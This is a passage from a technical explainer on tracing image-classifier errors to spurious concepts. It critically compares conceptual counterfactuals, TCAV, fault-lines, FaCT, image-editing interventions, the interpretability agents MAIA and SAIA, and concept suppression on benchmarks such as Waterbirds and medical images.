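Normally nobody knows the true cause of an error, so an explanation can't be checked against it. Abid and colleagues therefore used the twenty animal classifiers in which they had tied one class to one concept. For each classifier, they took 50 misclassified images of that class that lacked the concept, and counted how often the concept was among the three highest-scoring ones. On average, it was among them for 95% of the images. Three concepts picked at random would include it about 2% of the time.

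They also ran the program on a control model trained on animals in randomly chosen settings, and tested a one-concept version of the method. For each concept in the bank, this version adds one full unit of that concept and records how much the probability of the correct class rises. It found the planted concept for 91% of the images. The table shows seven of the twenty cases.

| Planted correlation | Full method | One-concept version | Control model | Accuracy with / without the concept |
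|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 100% | 100% | 0% | 76% / 12% |
| Elephant, building | 100% | 82% | 0% | 82% / 72% |
| Dog, horse | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% / 36% |
| Dog, chair | 98% | 36% | 0% | 74% / 54% |
| Bird, water | 96% | 100% | 66% | 78% / 42% |
| Dog, sand | 76% | 90% | 0% | 66% / 42% |
| Dog, grass | 70% | 78% | 0% | 96% / 56% |

Nearly all of the full method's advantage comes from the case of dogs with chairs. Without that case, both versions average about 94%. Across the twenty cases, the full method did better in six, the one-concept version in seven, and they tied in seven. An engineer who only wants to know which concepts to suspect could start with the one-concept version, which needs no choice of α or β.

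The control model's results vary more than its average suggests. Abid and colleagues give the average as 4%, although the figures for the separate cases average about 7%. In 17 of the 20 cases the figure was zero. But the program listed water for 66% of the misclassified birds, even though nobody had planted a link between birds and water in this model. Many birds in the random training photographs may have been on water, or the water vector may partly represent something about birds. An engineer who gets "water" as an explanation for a misclassified bird therefore can't assume that her training set has an unusual fault.

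The planted concept also often ranked third, so the success rate fell when Abid and colleagues counted only the top one or two concepts. For the dogs without snow, those top concepts were sometimes "muzzle" or "dog". These are hardly useful as explanations, because they mean only that the classifier would have recognised the dog if the picture had looked more like a dog.

### Naming the correlation and explaining the error

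Averaged over the twenty cases, accuracy was 82% on images with the planted concept and 50% on images without it, which confirms that the classifiers depended on their planted concepts to some degree. These figures also show a problem with the 95%.

By the same rough estimate as for the snow classifier, 18 of every 50 errors on images without the concept would have happened anyway. Missing concepts would then account for about two thirds of the errors, yet the program ranked them in the top three for 95% of the errors.

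The clearest case is the elephants. Their accuracy was only ten points lower without a building in the picture, so about 18 of every 28 errors would have happened with one too, yet the program listed the missing building every time. For dogs on grass, by contrast, accuracy fell by 40 points, but the program listed grass for only 70% of the errors. These estimates are based on 50 images of each kind and could be fairly inaccurate. Still, the program seems better at detecting that a classifier has learned a correlation than at identifying which errors the correlation caused.

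Part of the reason may be that the program can add so much of each concept. It can raise the snow in an embedding to the level of the snowiest training picture, which is more than a typical photograph of a dog in snow contains. At that level, the classifier might label the image "dog" even if it would miss the same dog in ordinary snow.

### Derivatives and fault-lines

Abid and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ways of ranking concepts. One was the directional derivative from TCAV, computed for one image at a time. It put the planted concept in the top three only 0.3% of the time, worse than choosing at random. They point out that TCAV was meant to combine results from many images.

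That explanation must be incomplete, because when a layer is followed by a linear operation, the derivative and a full one-concept step should mostly agree on whether a concept helps. The main difference is that the derivative doesn't account for how far each concept's pictures spread along the vector. Either this scaling matters a great deal, or the comparison used the derivative of a different output.

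The other method, from *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020), explains a prediction with a fault-line, the smallest set of concepts that one would have to add to or delete from an image to change the prediction from one class to another. For a misclassified image, the engineer would choose the correct class as the second one. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a goat that would be classified as a sheep if wool were added and its beard and horns were removed.

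The procedure in that paper finds influential image regions with a heat-map method, clusters them by their embeddings, and treats each cluster as a concept. It uses TCAV's derivative to select the concepts that matter for each of the two classes. It then searches for a short list of changes, each of which deletes a concept of the predicted class or adds a concept of the other class. The search favours changes that put the other class ahead by a chosen amount. A concept can't be partly added or deleted, and nothing stops the search from adding one that is already there.

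In the planted-correlation test, CoCoX found the right concept for 73% of the images, but this was a version that Abid and colleagues wrote from the paper's description because the published code did not include the algorithm. They replaced the on-or-off changes with continuous amounts, used their own optimiser, and dropped the separate lists of concepts for each class. These changes made CoCoX quite similar to their own method, so the 73% is weak evidence of how well the original would perform.

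Akula and colleagues tested whether fault-lines help people predict what a classifier will do. Volunteers without a background in computer vision studied 25 images with explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers on eight new images without explanations. Those who had seen fault-lines scored 69%, those who had seen TCAV explanations scored 50%, and those who had seen only the classifier's answers scored 21%. Each group had just 12 people. The researchers had also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, so the volunteers saw better explanations than the algorithm alone would produce.

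### Images that already contain the concept

To test whether the bounds help, Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. The one-concept version attributed every error they show to both missing water and a missing bed, even when the dog was already in water or on a bed. With the bounds, the score for the concept already in the picture dropped, and the explanation included only the missing one. They show similar examples for dogs with snow, and for dogs associated with both horses and beds. But they don't report how often the bounds help, so these examples show only that the bounds can work.

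The bounds also depend on the probes to detect what is in the picture. On held-out pictures, the probe for water was 98% accurate, the one for snow 84% and the one for bed 77%. If those rates carry over to the misclassified photographs, the program will be wrong about whether a photograph contains a bed nearly a quarter of the time. It may then add a bed to a picture that already has one, or be unable to add one to a picture that has none. For a single image, the engineer can easily prevent this by looking at the picture and setting the bounds herself.

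### Weaker correlations and batches of errors

A real training set would rarely show every dog in snow. Abid and colleagues repeated the experiment with the planted concept in only some of the training images. They found that the program could identify the concept in most of the twenty cases once about 20% of the images had it.

Detecting such subtle correlations is impressive, but their subtlety makes the explanations of single errors harder to assess. If 20% of the training dogs appear with snow, the classifier is trained on many dogs without it, so many of its errors on dogs without snow probably have other causes. The accuracy check with and without the concept covers only the classifiers with complete correlations, so it is unknown how strongly the others relied on their planted concepts, or how many of their errors those concepts caused.

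Abid and colleagues also adapted the program to explain a batch of errors at once. This version looks for one set of weights that lowers the average penalty over the images, and uses the average of their bounds. In the same tests with partial correlations, the planted concept again ranked among the main causes.

Averaging the bounds weakens them. If a batch contains the kitchen dog, whose upper bound for snow is 1.27, and a dog already in snow, whose bound is 0, the average is 0.63. The program may then add 0.63 units of snow to both images, even though the second dog's own bound allows none. A batch explanation can also hide differences between errors. If half of the images are too dark and half are too bright, one shared weight for brightness cannot correct both halves. The engineer can avoid some of these problems by grouping the errors first.

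### A network with fixed embeddings

All twenty classifiers used the same ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. Abid and colleagues kept its embeddings fixed and trained only the last layer, which turns each 512-number embedding into scores for the five animals. A planted correlation could therefore affect only the weights of that layer.

This made the test easier, because the embeddings already contained information about snow that a linear probe could read, and training on snowy dogs did not change it. When engineers train a whole network, the embedding can change too. If "dog" and "snow" merged in it, as "red" and "triangle" nearly did in Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the program could not easily distinguish a missing dog feature from missing snow. The 95% figure does not measure how well the program would work in that case.

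The experiment also contains fewer independent tests than its thousand or so images, because the network is fixed and its last layer is linear. One unit of snow therefore changes the lead of "dog" over "cat" by the same amount in every photograph. With only two classes, the one-concept version would put the concepts in the same order for every image. With five classes, the order can vary with the animals that compete for the prediction, and the full method also takes into account which concepts are present. But if the program lists snow for one misclassified dog, it will probably list it for most of the others. It would be safer to treat the result as twenty tests, nine of them on dogs and seven on cats.

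The engineer can apply the method to an earlier layer, but she would need a new concept bank for it, and she could not judge from the test results how reliable the method was there.

### A list that is never empty

The program ranks concepts for every error, including errors unrelated to any concept in the bank. With 168 concepts to adjust, it will often find some combination that favours the correct class, so a corrected prediction is weak evidence that the named concepts caused the error. On skin photographs, the program sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues attribute these suggestions to similarities between vectors and leave it to the user to discard them.

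The bank also limits what an explanation can contain. If snow is missing from it, the program can only name concepts that resemble snow or tend to accompany it. In *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, Kumar (2026) warns that any fixed vocabulary may bias an explanation and miss important aspects of a model's computation. The usual alternative is to have an algorithm find directions in the network's embeddings. The explanation can then include concepts that nobody thought of, but someone has to work out what each direction means.

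### Splitting a logit into exact contributions

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses discovered concepts and does not search for a change. It builds a network in which each class's logit is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts.

The network consists of B-cos layers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and shrink the result when the weights and inputs point in different directions. In the simplest version, a layer multiplies the sum by the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the weights and the inputs. For weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an input of (5, 0), the sum is 3, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. A plain weighted sum with weights of (0.36, 0.48) would give the same output. For any one image, the whole network is therefore equivalent to a set of plain weighted sums, with no added constants left to explain.

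Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer. This small network rewrites the embedding at each grid position as a combination of a few learned directions, typically 8 to 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. Each direction serves as a concept. The later layers receive only the rewritten embeddings, so the image can affect the logits only through these concepts.

They used this to study a photograph of a basketball game that the network labelled "volleyball". Four concepts contributed to both the "volleyball" and "basketball" logits: the ball, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs. Another concept contributed only to "volleyball", and one more only to "basketball". A heat map had highlighted parts of the picture but had not shown why the network confused the two sports.

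The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but they don't necessarily explain why one was higher. Suppose the volleyball logit is 7, with 3 from the ball, 2 from jerseys and 2 from a net. The basketball logit is 6, with 3 from the ball, 2 from jerseys and 1 from a hoop. The ball is the largest contributor to both logits, but it doesn't affect which is higher because it adds the same amount to each. The volleyball logit is higher because the net adds 1 more than the hoop.

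Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report each contribution as a percentage of the positive contributions to its logit, which can obscure this. In the invented example, the ball makes up 43% of the volleyball logit and 50% of the basketball logit, which makes it appear to favour "basketball". To explain the error, an engineer should subtract the raw contributions.

The names of the concepts can also be unhelpful. An automatic labelling method named the first two shared concepts "balls" and "jerseys", but it named the people in sports shirts "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". It named the two concepts that separated the classes "volleyball" and "basketball". Saying that the network predicted volleyball because it detected "volleyball" doesn't help the engineer understand the error, unless she looks at the example images and finds a more specific property.

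A concept's exact contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. In a B-cos layer the weights depend on the input, so removing the ball would change the weights on everything else. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested removal separately, deleting concepts in order of contribution on eight images from each of 50 classes. The winning logit fell faster than when they ordered them by two existing measures of importance. In the earlier layers, much of the sharp drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but their ordering still did better when they left these concepts in place.

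The kitchen dog poses a more basic problem because an inactive concept contributes exactly zero, so missing snow would never appear in the list. The engineer would have to compare the image with correctly classified dogs and notice that snow contributed to their classification but not to this one's. Conceptual counterfactuals can identify an absent concept directly.

FaCT also cannot explain the errors of an ordinary classifier that is already in use. Its sums are exact only because of the B-cos layers, so the engineer would have to replace her network with one built with those layers. Adding the autoencoder to a B-cos network lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. But a network with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, as the bottleneck models did.

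### Embeddings that no photograph produces

A conceptual counterfactual moves an embedding without changing the photograph, and the new embedding may not belong to any photograph at all.

In ResNet-18, moving an image's embedding along a concept vector can produce an embedding that no image can have. Each of the 512 numbers in an embedding is an average of ReLU outputs, so none can be negative. A concept vector usually has some negative entries, so moving along it can make some of those numbers negative. With two numbers, for example, moving 0.5 along the vector (0.8, −0.6) takes an image at (0.1, 0.2) to (0.5, −0.1). The top part will still compute a prediction from this impossible embedding. The move in the worked example ends at (1.0, 0.2), which has no negative numbers, so this check does not rule it out.

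Even an embedding without negative numbers can be one that no image could produce. All its numbers are computed from the same pixels, so only some combinations can occur. Real snow would cover the kitchen floor, brighten the room and perhaps hide the dog's paws, and all of these would change the embedding. The counterfactual moves the embedding only along the snow vector, as if snow could appear without changing anything else. Training does not ensure that the network's output is correct for such embeddings.

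The validity bounds do not prevent this, because they limit each concept separately and the program computes them from the original embedding. Suppose the snow and "white" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding 1.27 units of snow moves the embedding by 1.9 along the snow vector and raises the margin for "white" by 1.14, even though the weight for "white" is zero. The new margin could be higher than that of any training picture. The program could also add "bathtub" and "field" together at full strength, since each amount is realistic by itself.

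Akula and colleagues face the same problem with fault-lines. They do not aim to produce realistic images, which they consider very difficult for datasets with many different kinds of classes.

Moving an image's embedding along a concept vector and decoding the result into an image can show what the vector changes. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study, does this for chest X-rays with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The study finds a vector for a condition such as an enlarged heart, adds it to or subtracts it from the compressed X-ray, and decodes both results. A radiologist can then compare the two images and judge whether the difference looks like an enlarged heart or something else. But the vector belongs to the autoencoder, so someone would have to run these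 images through a separate classifier to learn what that classifier relies on.

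## Changing the concept and watching the prediction

A conceptual counterfactual may suggest that more snow in the kitchen photograph would have changed the prediction from "cat" to "dog". The engineer can test this by adding snow to the photograph itself and running the classifier again. The new embedding then comes from actual pixels, so it must be one that a picture can produce.

This kind of test is an intervention because she changes the concept herself instead of comparing photographs that happen to differ in it. In the earlier example, missing snow was associated with errors only because the photographs without snow were usually darker. When she adds snow to one photograph, the breed, the pose and the furniture stay the same, and so do properties nobody has thought of, which stratifying can't control for. If the prediction changes, the edit must be the cause, but an edit usually changes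 more than the concept.

She can intervene in three ways, each with its own side effects.

| Intervention | What else may change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the concept in a real photograph | Brightness, objects that the edit covers, traces of the editing tool | An edit of equal size that leaves the concept alone |
| Generate matched images with and without the concept | Anything the image generator associates with the concept, such as breed or daylight | People who don't know the classifier's scores mark the images for the concept and for other properties |
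| Suppress the concept inside the model | Other concepts that overlap with it in the embedding | Suppressing the same number of concepts at random |

### Editing a real photograph

Covering the kitchen floor with snow also brightens the picture, hides the tiles and perhaps the dog's paws, and may leave unnatural edges. As a control, the engineer uses the same tool to cover the same pixels with white sand. Suppose she makes each edit separately to 100 misclassified dog photographs that contain no snow (the counts in this example are invented).

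| | Sand corrects the label | Sand does not |
|---|---|---|
| Snow corrects the label | 10 | 30 |
| Snow does not | 2 | 58 |

The snow edit corrects 40 errors and the sand edit corrects 12, so part of the effect comes from brightness, the hidden floor or the editing. In 32 photographs only one of the two edits works, and in 30 of these that edit is snow. If snow were no better than sand, each of the 32 would be equally likely to favor either edit, and a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a million.

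The table also helps explain single errors. If the kitchen dog is among the 30, the engineer has fairly good evidence that missing snow caused this error. If it is among the 10, sand would have corrected the label too, so she can't attribute the error to the missing snow. If it is among the 58, she should look for another cause.

Removing a concept is harder, because something has to take its place. If she replaces snow with grass, the prediction could change because the snow is gone or because the grass is there, so she should try several replacements. Editing models also make mistakes. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a program that runs image experiments on other networks. Its image generator and editor did not always produce the requested image, so the researchers instructed MAIA to phrase a removal as a replacement,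 such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, but some edits still failed.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues call their measure of reliance, the share of images that an added signal moves into the suspected class, the **spurious score**. Written as a formula, it is

P( f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ),

where x is an image without the signal, x + c is the same image with the signal added, f gives the predicted class and j is the suspected class.

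To compute the score for snow and "dog", the engineer might start with 500 snowless photographs of cats, bears, birds and elephants. The classifier already labels 20 of them "dog", so she leaves those out. After she adds snow to the other 480, it labels 432 of them "dog". The score is 432/480, or 0.90, which is above Adebayo and colleagues' threshold of 0.85. When she adds white sand instead, the classifier labels only 24 of the 480 "dog", a score of 0.05, so brightness and editing explain little of the effect.

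Adebayo and colleagues knew what signal to add because they had put it into the training images themselves. In one case they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all patients who had not reached puberty, and they could paste the same tag onto test images. Snow varies in appearance, so the engineer's artificial snow may not look much like the snow in the training photographs. If it doesn't, the score will be too low.

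Even a correct score of zero doesn't rule out reliance on snow. Suppose snow adds 2 to the dog logit, and the cat logit is 5 higher than the dog logit in every cat photograph. Adding snow reduces the gap to 3, so no labels change. But in a snowless dog photograph where the cat logit is only 1 higher, adding snow would correct the label. To study errors on snowless dogs, the engineer should therefore also replace the snow in correctly classified photographs of dogs and count how many lose the label "dog".

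### Matched images from a generator

A text-to-image generator can produce hundreds of pictures of dogs with and without snow. But the prompt "a dog in snow" may produce mostly huskies and "a dog on a carpet" mostly terriers, so the two sets differ in breed as well. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie" (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025). The engineer can reduce this problem by specifying the same breed, pose and lighting in both prompts, but she still has to check the pictures.

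Some newer tools work with the generator's internal features, as *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) does with StyleGAN. The paper found that two networks with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features, one more on global, low-level cues and the other on finer details. It warns that if the generator does not separate features cleanly, the tool may mistake a relevant feature for a spurious one, or the reverse. Entangled concept vectors pose the same problem, but here it affects the test images.

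MAIA combines an image generator and an image editor. It uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short Python programs that run its experiments. These programs can retrieve the 15 real images that produce the highest output, generate or edit images, and record the classifier's response. They can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier results, which limits confirmation bias. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that MAIA needed human supervision, because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from too few images.

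### An agent that checks its own conclusion

Li and colleagues built SAIA on the same design but added a test of the final conclusion. It starts with a classifier and a class, such as "teddy bear", and proceeds as follows:

1. SAIA proposes attributes that might affect the score, such as the setting or the colour of the bear.
2. It writes programs that generate and edit images to test these attributes, looks at the scores and revises its list. When it has enough evidence, it states a conclusion, for example that the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
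3. A separate language model reads this conclusion and writes 20 prompts for pictures of teddy bears. Ten include the attribute and should score high, and ten lack it and should score low.
4. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for what the high-scoring pictures really have in common and returns to the first step.

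In the teddy bear example, the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA replaced "educational settings" with interaction with a child. It may repeat the cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Instead of making the 20 pictures matched pairs, Li and colleagues deliberately let everything except the attribute vary within each group, so that the conclusion has to hold for many kinds of picture. This works if the other properties vary in the same way in both groups. If the generator draws more children in classrooms than elsewhere, the groups will differ in both setting and number of children, and only further edits can separate the two effects.

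### A benchmark with the reliance written in

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models that cover 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on an object's colour or material, its setting or state, and the age or gender of a person near it. They deliberately gave some models unusual preferences. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly when a man wears the apron.

Each model combines two existing networks with a rule. For a vase model that relies on flowers, an object detector looks for a vase. If it finds none, the model returns a low random score. If it finds one, the second network checks for flowers. The model returns the detector's full score if there are flowers and a reduced score if there are none.

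The number α sets how strongly the model relies on the concept. Li and colleagues describe α as the factor that multiplies the score, but they also treat 0.9 as a stronger reliance than 0.5. These statements conflict, because multiplying a score by 0.9 lowers it less than multiplying it by 0.5. The results make sense if α is the share of the score that the model removes when the concept is missing. A vase that scores 0.8 with flowers would then score 0.08 without them at α = 0.9, and 0.4 at α = 0.5.

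Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other methods. The first, in the style of an earlier system called MILAN, describes the highest-scoring real images without running experiments. The second is a version of MAIA with the same tools and language model as SAIA. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the best conclusion. They also scored the true description of each model as an upper limit.

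Their main measure, the **predictiveness score**, is the share of 20 new generated images for which the conclusion correctly predicts a high or low score. If a conclusion is right about 9 of the 10 images that should score high and 7 of the 10 that should score low, its predictiveness is 16/20, or 0.8. Li and colleagues plotted the average scores as curves without giving the numbers. SAIA's curve rose over the rounds at both strengths, passed those of all three competitors and approached the upper limit. It was lower for the models with unusual preferences.

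This measure somewhat favours SAIA, because SAIA revises its conclusion until it does well on nearly the same test. The ten-agent method shares some of this advantage, since it picks its most predictive conclusion, but SAIA still beat it. For a more independent comparison, a language model judged which of two conclusions was closer in meaning to the true description. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's conclusion over each competitor's 59–62% of the time, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference.

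This benchmark doesn't test claims about training data. The vase model responds to flowers because Li and colleagues wrote a rule, not because it was trained on images in which most vases held flowers. SAIA can therefore be right about what the model relies on without providing evidence about where such reliance comes from. Learned reliance is also likely to be less clear-cut. The rule responds to one attribute that is either present or absent, whereas a network trained on photos of dogs in snow may respond partly to snow, partly to whiteness and partly to open sky.

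The rule also allows only one form of reliance, in which a missing attribute weakens a correct detection. Flowers without a vase still get a low score, so adding flowers to pictures of other things would give a spurious score near zero. Success on the benchmark therefore shows that SAIA can find the kind of reliance the engineer suspects for the kitchen dog, but not that it can find signals that trigger a class by themselves, like the hospital tag.

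### Findings in two widely used models

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two models in which nobody had deliberately built a reliance on particular attributes. The first was CLIP, the joint image-text model, and its score was the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence such as "A picture of a scientist". The second was the driving version of YOLOv8, an object detector. They then collected real photographs with and without each attribute to see whether the results held up. Each cell gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

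| Model and concept | Attribute | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference always had the same direction in real and generated images, but its size changed a lot. For bikers it was 0.03 in generated images and 0.15 in real ones. For a fifth concept, CLIP's "wine glass", it shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. Generated images alone therefore can't reliably show how much an attribute matters in use.

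Li and colleagues selected the real photographs instead of editing them, so this comparison again shows only an association. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera or partly behind parked cars. Testing the crosswalk itself would require painting over its stripes in real photographs and, as a control, painting over an equal area of plain road.

Whether these are faults depends on the task, as with the water behind a waterbird. The classroom is often almost the only sign that a person is a teacher, so it is reasonable evidence for CLIP to use. But a car's detector has to find pedestrians wherever they cross, so it shouldn't depend on the setting.

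### Two concepts at once

A model can also rely on a combination of attributes. Li and colleagues built ten more models to test this. Five needed two attributes together, such as a bench being wooden and being on a beach. The other five needed only one of the two.

| Attributes the agent found | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" models, SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| "And" models, MAIA version | 0% | 80% | 20% |
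| "Or" models, SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| "Or" models, MAIA version | 0% | 40% | 60% |

With five models of each type, 80% is four models and 20% is one. If both types were equally hard for SAIA and it solved five of the ten, at least four of those five would be "and" models about one time in ten by chance. So the gap between the types is uncertain, though there is good reason to expect one.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops looking once it has found one attribute. This can explain only one of its four failures on the "or" models, because in the other three it found neither. Another likely reason is that changing one attribute at a time often has no effect in these models. A wooden bench on a beach keeps its high score if it is moved to a park, because it is still wooden, or if it is made metal, because it is still on the beach. The score drops only when both change. For this bench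 model, SAIA's answer was traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which is wrong but understandable, since such benches are often wooden.

If snow and a leash are each enough for the classifier to predict "dog", removing just one from a photograph that has both won't change the prediction, so neither will seem to matter. An engineer who suspects two concepts should therefore make four versions of each image, with both concepts, only the first, only the second, and neither.

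### When the generator or the agent is wrong

Li and colleagues ran two tests of how errors in the image generator affect SAIA. In the first, they replaced half of the generator's prompts with empty ones, so it drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these corrupted trials, then changed its approach or ignored the pictures. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, so SAIA would probably miss the generator's more typical mistakes more often, such as changing the breed along with the snow.

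The second test used a tie detector that relied on a man being present. Li and colleagues replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the correct reliance every time but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, because the agent then had little chance to see how the detector responded without one. A generator with the same bias as the classifier can therefore hide a reliance.

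Both tests measure how well the agent handles errors, but not how often an ordinary generator's images fail to match the prompt. The engineer has to count those mismatches herself in the images she uses.

The agent's language model can introduce errors too, because it may know or guess the answer without learning it from the experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using an agent that explains parts of language models. They compared its explanations with those from six published human analyses. The agent did reasonably well, but no better overall than the same language model given a fixed set of results and made to answer at once. The model also showed signs of having memorised one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues.

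SAIA faces the same risk, since anyone could guess that a vase detector responds to flowers. The models with unusual preferences guard against this, and SAIA scores lower on them, which suggests that prior expectations influence it. A guess from the class name alone would have been a useful extra baseline. Researchers still use agents of this type for everyday work. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, uses MAIA with smaller, locally run models to name visual concepts, and limits it to 25 rounds.

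### Suppressing concepts inside the model

The engineer can remove a concept from the embedding instead of changing the picture, then let the rest of the network compute the prediction. This edit can also repair a model that nobody can retrain.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes a simple version of this test, on a ResNet-18 trained on four dog breeds, each shown mostly against one type of background. The test images paired the breeds with different backgrounds. The agent, MAIA, examined 50 of the 512 numbers in the last embedding and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new last layer that used only these 22 raised test accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7%. Using 22 numbers chosen at random gave about 70.5%, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer numbers.

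*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, University of Hamburg, 2026) suppresses concepts without changing any weights. The method needs images with class labels but no labels for the suspected concept. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the model assigned to that class. It then finds a small number of directions (ten for photographs) that can be added together in non-negative amounts to approximate each patch's embedding. Each direction serves as a concept, and a person can see what it represents by looking at the patches with the largest amounts of it.

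To find the suspicious concepts, the method moves the embedding of each misclassified image one step in the direction that lowers the −ln p penalty for the correct label, and records which concepts appear or disappear. A waterbird that the model missed still has the body of a waterbird, so a concept that the step adds is more likely to be water than a part of the bird. The bias score is the average of the rate at which the step adds the concept to missed members of the class and the rate at which it removes the concept from images wrongly assigned to the class. In both rates, changes in the opposite direction count as negative.

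Suppose the step adds "open water" to 28 of 40 missed waterbirds and removes it from 30 of 50 landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, with no changes the other way. The bias score is (0.70 + 0.60)/2, or 0.65. Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept that scores above 0.55. They subtract the concept's amount from the embedding, scale the result back to the original length and pass it to the top part of the network.

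They measure the effect by **worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and concept the model handles worst. Waterbirds has four groups, because each type of bird can appear on land or on water. Bird and background matched in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. CelebA also has four groups, because men and women can each be blond or not. The third dataset, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy over ten runs, with standard errors.

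| Dataset | Unchanged model | Suspicious concepts suppressed | Same number suppressed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% ± 1.5 | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 43.7% ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4% ± 2.5 | 53.8% ± 4.1 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% ± 5.1 | 23.0% ± 12.5 | 11.1% ± 9.5 |

The result is clearest on Waterbirds, where suppressing the suspicious concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. The advantage over random suppression is 20 points, about twice its standard error. Most of the suppressed concepts were recognisable as vegetation or open water. One concept, which appeared in about half of the runs, showed both autumn leaves and a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern, so suppressing it may also remove some evidence about the bird.

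On CelebA, the random control varied so much that the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test set also contains only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 women who are not blond. If blond men are the worst group, the 10.4-point improvement amounts to about 19 men.

It is also unclear what the method suppressed on CelebA. The known correlation is with gender, but none of the concepts matched gender closely. The patches showed hair, lips, foreheads and eye make-up, which are partial clues to gender. Hair is also the feature the classifier is supposed to use. Suppressing a direction can show that the model uses it, but the engineer still has to use pictures to check that the direction is named correctly, as she would for a concept vector.

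On Colored MNIST, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the network had learned to use colour. Vitry and colleagues think that colour and shape overlap so much in the network's embedding that removing one damages the other. Random suppression did even more harm, which suggests that Vitry and colleagues had chosen the right concepts but could not remove them cleanly. A drop in accuracy after suppression is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't rely on a concept.

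Repairs inside a frozen model have also had limited effect so far. Vitry and colleagues cite methods that retrain some or all of the network using background or gender labels. These methods reach 87–93% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, though with a larger network, and 81–89% on CelebA.

Suppression cannot test whether missing snow caused the error on the kitchen dog, because that photograph has no snow to suppress. The engineer has to add snow instead. She could suppress "indoors", but that would test a different hypothesis, that the kitchen itself counts in favour of "cat".

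## Tracing the error to the training data and repairing it

If the snow edit corrects the kitchen dog's label and the sand edit does not, the engineer still can't tell whether the training set has a problem or what that problem is.

### One score, several faults

Abid and colleagues found strongly negative concept scores, which suggest removing a concept, in three kinds of medical error, each with a different cause.

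In the first case, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell 114 skin conditions apart. The training data had 259 photographs of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin, 137 on intermediate skin and 24 on dark skin. They explained 24 misclassified test photographs of this condition on dark skin. In 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier's overall accuracy was 20%, and Abid and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each skin tone, so many of the 24 errors might have happened on light skin too. The number of errors is also hard to reconcile with their random split, which put 80% of the collection into the training set. With 24 such photographs in training, one would expect about six in the test set.

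The second case is the classifier for collapsed lungs trained only on frontal X-rays. Abid and colleagues picked 150 side views from another hospital that it had misclassified, and "lateral view" had the most negative score in all of them. If they used the second-to-last layer, as in their animal experiments, removing "lateral view" shifts the output the same way for every X-ray, so the 150 results are close to a single result repeated. That shift can correct either missed collapsed lungs or false alarms, but not both.

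In the third case, the program suggested removing blur from one skin photograph and hair from another, so the photographs themselves may be the problem. A dermatologist confirmed that the blur and hair were plausible reasons for the errors.

All three cases produce the same kind of score, but they need different remedies. The skin classifier needs more training photographs of dark skin. The X-ray classifier needs side views in its training data, or a rule that it receives only frontal ones. The blurred photograph may just need to be retaken.

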